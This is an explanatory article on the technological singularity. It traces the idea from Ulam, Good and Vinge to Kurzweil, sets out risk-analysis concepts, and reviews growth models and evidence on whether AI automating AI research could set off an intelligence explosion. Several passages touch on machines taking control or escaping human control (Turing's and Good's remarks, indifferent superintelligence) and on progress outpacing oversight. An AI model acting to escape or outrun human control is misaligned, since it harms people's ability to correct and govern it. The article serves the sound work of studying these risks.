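# The technological singularity and the case for analysing the risks of AI systems now in use

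## What is meant by a technological singularity, and what is risk analysis?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change would be too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it by taking over the work of designing better AI. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors shaped the idea. Risk analysis is the practice of working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, in order to decide what to do. Its vocabulary owes much to engineers who argued over nuclear reactors. Some AI researchers now hold that the prospect of a singularity is a reason to analyse the risks of current AI systems without delay.

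### The idea and its dates

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's, and mentioned neither an intelligent machine nor a mechanism. He also recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that von Neumann then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.

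Von Neumann had come closer to describing a mechanism in his theory of automata, which covered machines that build other machines. He proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above that level each machine can build more capable ones and the process "can become explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote this passage in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and use it as a model for self-improving AI.

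Others reached the idea by thinking about intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The version that lasted came from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

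Some later writers leave the condition out. For example, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) ends the quotation just before it. The omission matters because nothing in the argument guarantees that the machine will be docile. Yet Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

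Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argues that more intelligent minds can solve problems faster. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. A mind greater than ours would run such trials faster still, and could create even more intelligent minds in ever shorter times. For people, this would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

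He also wrote that the technical means for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he set the date at 2045. He extended existing trends, above all the falling price of computation, and calculated that by 2045 a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains together. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than fall behind them. In his account the trends continue smoothly through 2045, and he describes what follows in some detail, which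 is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that such accounts contradict one another, although their supporters tend to cite them together.

### Outcome, process and mechanism

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for three things, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish. The singularity is the hypothetical end state. An intelligence explosion is the process that would lead there, in which AI itself sharply accelerates AI progress, so that years of advances happen in months or less. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that would drive this process, a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

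Any of the three can occur without the others. AI systems might help to build their successors for decades with no explosion, if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Economists have borrowed growth equations to study whether that would happen. An explosion might run for some months, use up the available gains and stop at a level that people still understand. Superhuman intelligence might also arrive without runaway improvement. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. In the same article, he argued that a singularity was improbable because we might have to program most of that intelligence "painfully ourselves".

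The strict sense of "recursive", which Zhang and colleagues trace to Yudkowsky, requires a system to improve its own ability to improve. A computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection does not qualify, because it gets no better at anything. Neither does a program that becomes more accurate without changing how it learns. Good's passage fits a looser sense, in which one machine designs a better successor. The looser sense is more relevant to today's AI companies, where engineers and AI systems build the next model together and no single system has to rewrite itself.

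The term "singularity" can also mislead, because in mathematics it means a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. As Walsh notes, the function 1/(1−t) has a singularity because it grows without limit as t approaches 1. The function 2^t doubles at each step but always stays finite, and many proponents of a technological singularity claim only this kind of growth. Walsh adds that the claim depends on how intelligence is measured. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has settled which scale is right.

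### Eden's test

A decade ago the computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to find out whether the competing accounts had anything in common. He wrote for the Sapience Project, a think tank in London, after years of conferences and an edited volume in which supporters and critics answered each other. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts share three elements:

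- acceleration, meaning growth along an upward curve in some quantity such as intelligence or computations per dollar;
- discontinuity, a turning point in human history;
- superintelligence, minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score would no longer mean anything.

He compared the discontinuity to a black hole. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary that no outside observer can see past, and superintelligence would mark a similar boundary in time.

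These accounts of the singularity each meet only some of Eden's criteria. Von Neumann's remark contains acceleration and discontinuity but no superintelligence. Vinge had already noticed the omission. He suspected that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress, and called superhuman intellect the essence of the matter. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier appearance of other complex systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, but he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. By Eden's criteria, that is a claim about acceleration, not about an event horizon.

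The test is still loose, because Eden allows the turning point to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades and lets acceleration refer to quantities as different as economic output and the flow of energy through matter. He also chose which accounts to count as careful, in a report written to defend the debate against people who mocked it. The three elements are more useful as a checklist for finding out what a speaker means than as proof that speakers agree.

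Eden also distinguished scenarios in which the superintelligence is artificial from those in which it is human, the result of what Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA). Vinge's four routes to the singularity cover both kinds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplification was probably the easier route. Writers on the artificial kind tend to describe a threat to human existence, while writers on the amplified kind tend to describe an end to disease and ageing. The case for analysing the risks of AI systems rests on the artificial kind. Eden stressed that serious authors on this kind worry about machines indifferent to human interests, and reject the hostile robots of the cinema. He wrote that if there is any truth in their concerns,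 society must not allow a "policy vacuum".

### The three questions of risk analysis

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) reports that the committee gave up after four years and recommended that each author explain their own usage. Kaplan preferred the definition that he and Garrick, a fellow engineer, had published in the first issue of the society's journal. That paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), proposed that analysing a risk means answering three questions: What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences?

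The answers form a table in which each row gives a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of rows, R = {(s, p, x)}. For example, one row in Kaplan's later talk lists a fire or explosion with a probability of 0.01% and damage of $100,000, two injuries and harm to reputation.

The 1981 paper explains the remaining terms with the example of crossing an ocean. The ocean is a *hazard*, a source of danger that exists whether or not anyone sets sail. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and someone who crosses it on a large liner runs a small one. The *consequence*, drowning, is the same for both, but its *likelihood* is lower on the liner, so the liner counts as a *safeguard*. Better safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around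 the corner is in less danger than one who does not. Much of the case for analysing AI systems early is that knowing about a hazard reduces the risk.

Engineers often compress the table into one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the common formula as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. The objection is especially strong for the singularity, where the feared outcome is enormous and its probability is disputed.

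Kaplan and Garrick argued that an event that has never happened can be given a probability, because probability, as they used the word, measures a state of knowledge. Analysts with little data cannot measure a frequency, which needs repeated trials, so they have to work with degrees of belief, which need only evidence. Kaplan and Garrick also acknowledged that every table of scenarios omits those nobody has thought of, and they proposed adding a row labelled "other" with its own probability. They pointed out that this omission counts against every option, since the alternatives to building a reactor also have unimagined scenarios.

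In AI, the natural subject for the three questions is a *system in use*, meaning an AI system that does real work. Some of these systems are public, such as a chatbot that a company sells. AI developers also use their own systems internally, often before any public release, for instance to write software or to run the experiments that lead to their next model. An analysis that covered only products on sale would therefore miss systems that take part in the feedback loop.

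Outsiders are also badly placed to judge internal systems, because risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense depends on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said no. A public that does not know what an AI company runs internally is in roughly the same position.

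Kaplan advised starting every risk assessment with a clear description of the scenario in which all goes to plan, because failures are departures from it. An analyst can write that description for a system in use, such as a coding assistant, whatever method of analysis follows, but nobody can yet write one for a hypothetical superintelligence of the kind Good imagined.

### The argument in four steps

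The two ideas meet in an argument that its defenders seldom set out in full:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible, and soon enough to matter for decisions made now.
2. It would leave people little time to respond once it had begun.
3. Analysis of present AI systems would improve the response.
4. Therefore the analysis of present AI systems is urgent.

People dispute every step. Walsh doubts the runaway in step 1 but still wants planning for the effects of AI on work and war to start today, so someone can reject the singularity and still support planning now. Step 2 depends on how long the turning point lasts, which Eden puts at anywhere from a few hours to several decades. A change within hours would be a disaster for slow institutions, but they might absorb one that took decades.

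The idea of the singularity itself raises a difficulty for step 3. If Vinge was right that we will have to discard our existing models of the world, findings about today's AI systems may no longer apply. The more drastic the predicted change, the less analysis of present systems can help. Defenders of step 3 have to show that some of these findings will also hold for the systems people fear. Step 4 needs a further premise about how analysts should use their time, since the months spent looking for signs of a coming intelligence explosion could instead go to studying harms that AI systems already cause.

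## How could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Good claimed in a single sentence that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and his only support for this step was the word "unquestionably". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote the passage as an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version reveals an assumption that Good left unstated, and economists have since tried to quantify it.

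### From better machines to an explosion

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
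4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a decision to prevent their creation. The timescale is cautious, because "soon" means within decades and premise 1 could take centuries.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction yields human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train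 for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so premise 2 looks more likely to be true now than it did in 2010.

Premise 3 is Good's own contribution. Suppose a machine slightly more intelligent than any person builds a successor that is more intelligent again by the same margin, and each successor does the same. Gains of this size continue only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent machines are not better designers, or because returns diminish. For example, if a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the combined gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion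 even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said.

The proportionality thesis also sets no timetable, since each step could take a century. Chalmers argues for "soon" by adding the premise that such machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. An explosion therefore requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, that each round not take too long, and that people let the process continue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that even if AI can do all AI research, the work may have to wait for some scarce input such as computing power.

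Critics who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing can still accept a version of the argument. Chalmers shows that it needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that one. He found such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version fits today's AI companies better than Good's does, because their systems might become superb at AI research and stay mediocre at much else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their models by distinguishing "narrow" from "broad" capabilities.

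### Once round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process could work inside an AI company. AI systems that do research and development (R&D) enlarge the company's effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and these enlarge the workforce again. Its 22 authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

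Suppose a company's AI systems find a way to run its models with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, run each copy faster, or use the freed computing power for a more capable model. In each case, its AI systems do more or better research the following month, and some of that research goes into the next improvement.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. But the first AI systems to match experts may be expensive to run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software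 Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers systems that need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people.

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the difference this time would be how much of the work AI takes over. If people still have to do half the steps in a project, one after another, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. As the human share shrinks, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one.

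### Software, chip design and chip production

Software is only one of the places where AI can feed back into AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the techniques for getting more out of a trained model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and better chips make better AI possible.
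- In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, and so increase the number of chips.

Software can improve fastest because its delays are the shortest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A new chip technology has to be introduced in factories, which then need many months to make a useful number of chips. A new factory takes years to build.

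Forethought also expects companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate the data they need. Chip research would be harder to automate. Its researchers work at firms that do not build AI, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and must test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

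Software is the fastest loop but the least likely to sustain accelerating progress by itself, according to Forethought's very rough odds: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas twice as much software research may not produce twice the improvement. If the software loop proved too weak, an explosion could still come through chips and factories. In one of Forethought's scenarios, such an explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. Governments would have more warning of this kind of explosion because new factories take years to build and are hard to hide, while a software explosion could happen inside existing data centres.

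### The growth equation

The software loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI systems that write papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress is slowing because each doubling takes longer than the last.

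Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and all of them together take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever a doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

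Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general form. He starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
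- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the speed of progress by only 41%.
- β (beta), which is greater than 0, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can achieve by 29%.

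With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down, because β is above zero. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. AI could supply them instead. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

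dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In a pure software loop the computing power stays fixed, so δ · C^λ is a constant. Call it k:

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

A higher A now enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. If λ is greater than β, then p is above 1 and growth accelerates. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If β is greater, percentage growth slows even though AI does all the work.

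The table compares three values of p in a worked example where A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| p | First three doublings (years) | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 | 1.78 | 4 | 400 |

With p = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings takes two years in total, so the curve rises without limit as it approaches the two-year mark. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. But after six months the three curves are still close together, so a company with rough measurements would struggle to tell which one it was on.

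The exponent may also change. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general quantity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1%, and they expect it to change as different inputs become scarce. A value above 1 would then produce a temporary acceleration, which might last for two doublings or twenty.

Much of the literature uses a different number, r, which Chan and colleagues call the "returns to research effort". Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model, with labour growing at a steady rate, r equals λ/β. Both r and p cross 1 where λ equals β, but the same r can go with different values of p. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2 but p is 1.25. A published estimate of r therefore cannot replace p in the growth equation. Ord, however,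 uses the letter r for the exponent written here as p.

Because A measures efficiency, the equation strictly describes a rapidly growing supply of AI labour of constant quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. He also sees a limit on what the extra labour could achieve. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and in fields without such checks even unlimited computing power might not be enough.

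These sources are not fully independent. Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote both of its articles and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and all of them build on the same family of growth models. They agree about the tipping point because they share the same mathematics, so their agreement does not show that AI research fits those models.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

If p is above 1 in the growth equation, A becomes infinite at a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If the speed of progress is proportional to A · log(A) instead of a power of A, then A eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Progress could take this form if AI researchers benefited slightly from one another's work, so that each one's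 contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

The general test is to add up the time needed for each small gain in A as A increases without limit. If the total is finite, the growth curve has a vertical asymptote. When the growth rate is A · log(A), the total is infinite, so there is no vertical asymptote. Although Kurzweil is associated with the singularity, he preferred this formula because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

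Only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way, and Ord would consider them a minor case if improvements fed back instantly, as the growth equation assumes. In practice, improvements feed back in steps. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI research, the steps can last for months. Ord calls the time one round of the loop takes the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics.

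With a fixed generation time, A cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose p is still 1.5, as in the worked example, but the gains feed back only once every three months, about the time it takes to train a leading model. After two years, when the smooth curve has gone to infinity, A is about 18. After three years it is about 1,700. This growth is still faster than exponential and would alarm anyone who had to manage it.

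An asymptote requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could in principle happen without any rise in intelligence.

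Ord proves that shorter rounds matter more than bigger improvements. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, A can reach infinity in a finite time even if each round adds less than the one before, as long as the total gains have no upper limit. If the generation time shrinks too slowly, no improvement per round is large enough. Rounds that last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length has no upper limit.

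Forethought suggests that AI companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten their training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could allow a run a third as long and a model ten times larger. If every run were somewhat faster than the last, it argues, training time could eventually approach zero. Under Ord's theorem, this would still not guarantee an asymptote, because the runs might shorten too slowly. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the program that manages its own work, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

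He considers a different path quite plausible. As AI takes over research, the generation time falls from human timescales towards machine timescales. While it is falling, growth is faster than exponential. Once it can fall no further, progress continues as a very steep exponential. Progress then levels off as the AI approaches some limit, which could be set by the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm and might be far below the best intelligence possible.

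### Why the warning does not need an infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI capabilities will literally become infinite. Researchers treat the asymptote as a sign that the model must break down before the date of the asymptote and that something it leaves out will take over. Some measures of ability can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them.

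Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently, which can obscure this point. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the condition that p is above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean only that years of progress happen in months or less, which is the claim behind most current warnings.

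That claim can be true even if progress never accelerates after the initial jump. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further, so each year brings a decade's progress. Progress could also be fast in a feedback loop that is fizzling out. Forethought works through an example with r = 0.7, in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. The first 300 days would bring five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. By Forethought's very rough comparison, that is similar to the yearly growth in the capacity of leading systems today. But it would begin with AI that could already do all the work of AI research, and it would need no new chips.

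Step 2 of the argument for urgent risk analysis, that people would have little time to respond, therefore requires a large speed-up, but not one that keeps growing. Ord expects faster AI research to outpace safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and react. Larger jumps between released models would also remove the chance to learn from the faults of the models in between.

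He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, because growth figures alone are not enough to tell whether AI capability is approaching a vertical asymptote. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would look as if it were. But the same figures fit the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no vertical asymptote.

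## Is an intelligence explosion likely, and has it begun?

Whether real AI research meets the growth equation's condition for accelerating progress is an empirical question. The fullest recent review of the evidence is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible but has not begun, because the productivity gains from AI are still too small to sustain accelerating progress. They call the evidence preliminary. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have inside knowledge and a stake in the answer.

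The paper sets out four frictions that could stop the feedback loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot take over, and processes that take time no matter who runs them. Researchers have measured some of these frictions far better than others.

### Diminishing returns

Ideas have become harder to find in most fields that economists have examined. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by spending far more on people and equipment. Thorstad,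 a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

People who model the feedback loop accept this, but they think an AI workforce might grow fast enough to compensate. This requires returns to research effort, r, above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

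The true value of r could also lie outside these intervals. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Their data also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Some software improvements help only in large training runs, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that also needed more chips, and r would be lower if the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, and including them would raise r.

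From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. Nine doublings then take:

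4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By that point the growth rate would have risen more than tenfold, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. This holds only if AI does all the research, r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears.

The averaged λ of 1.40 is odd because the usual model caps λ at 1, and a higher value would mean that each researcher achieves more as the field gets more crowded. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and β were low enough to keep r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation is conservative in starting from today's pace, with no initial boost from the automated workforce.

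### Computing power and data

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a huge AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, lists this among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires only that λ is greater than β, as in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require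 β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They gathered figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all, and looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. With raw computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, because the companies bought much more of it as its price fell. If that is the right input, an explosion is possible.

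In a second version, Whitfill and Wu used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers cannot replace missing experiments at all.

The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and some of them are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their method relies on changes over time, so a constant error in that fraction would not matter, but a fraction that drifted could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D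 computing power in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the assumed one-third, but outsiders cannot check.

The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that AI researchers might learn to do it better. More efficient software would not by itself let a company run more near-frontier experiments, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but increases the effective size of the leading models by the same proportion.

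Software gains may depend on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only as long as companies kept running bigger training runs. With a fixed number of chips, capability would then stall even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms. A more hopeful explanation is that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might find other kinds if they stopped getting more chips.

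Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Training on tasks with automatic checks gets around both problems. This works well for AI research, where a system can try a change and measure the result, but less well for biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any near-term acceleration to be narrow. AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

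### Tasks that AI cannot take over

Thorstad argues that a single persistent bottleneck would slow self-improvement. If a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

The newest study of the problem, dated 27 October 2026, is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the growth equation merges. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it delivers per unit of computing power on those tasks. Merging them implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible.

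In his model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI supplies much more labour for the tasks already automated, but the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. An explosion doesn't require AI to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

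Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output when AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do some of the tasks:

highest possible output = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the output of the human researchers alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ now stands for how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. Thorstad's limit of ten corresponds to α = 0.9 and σ = 0, where no task can make up for any other. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 times human output when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine-tenths. In the second case, the remaining tenth of the work still limits output, but only after a very large speed-up.

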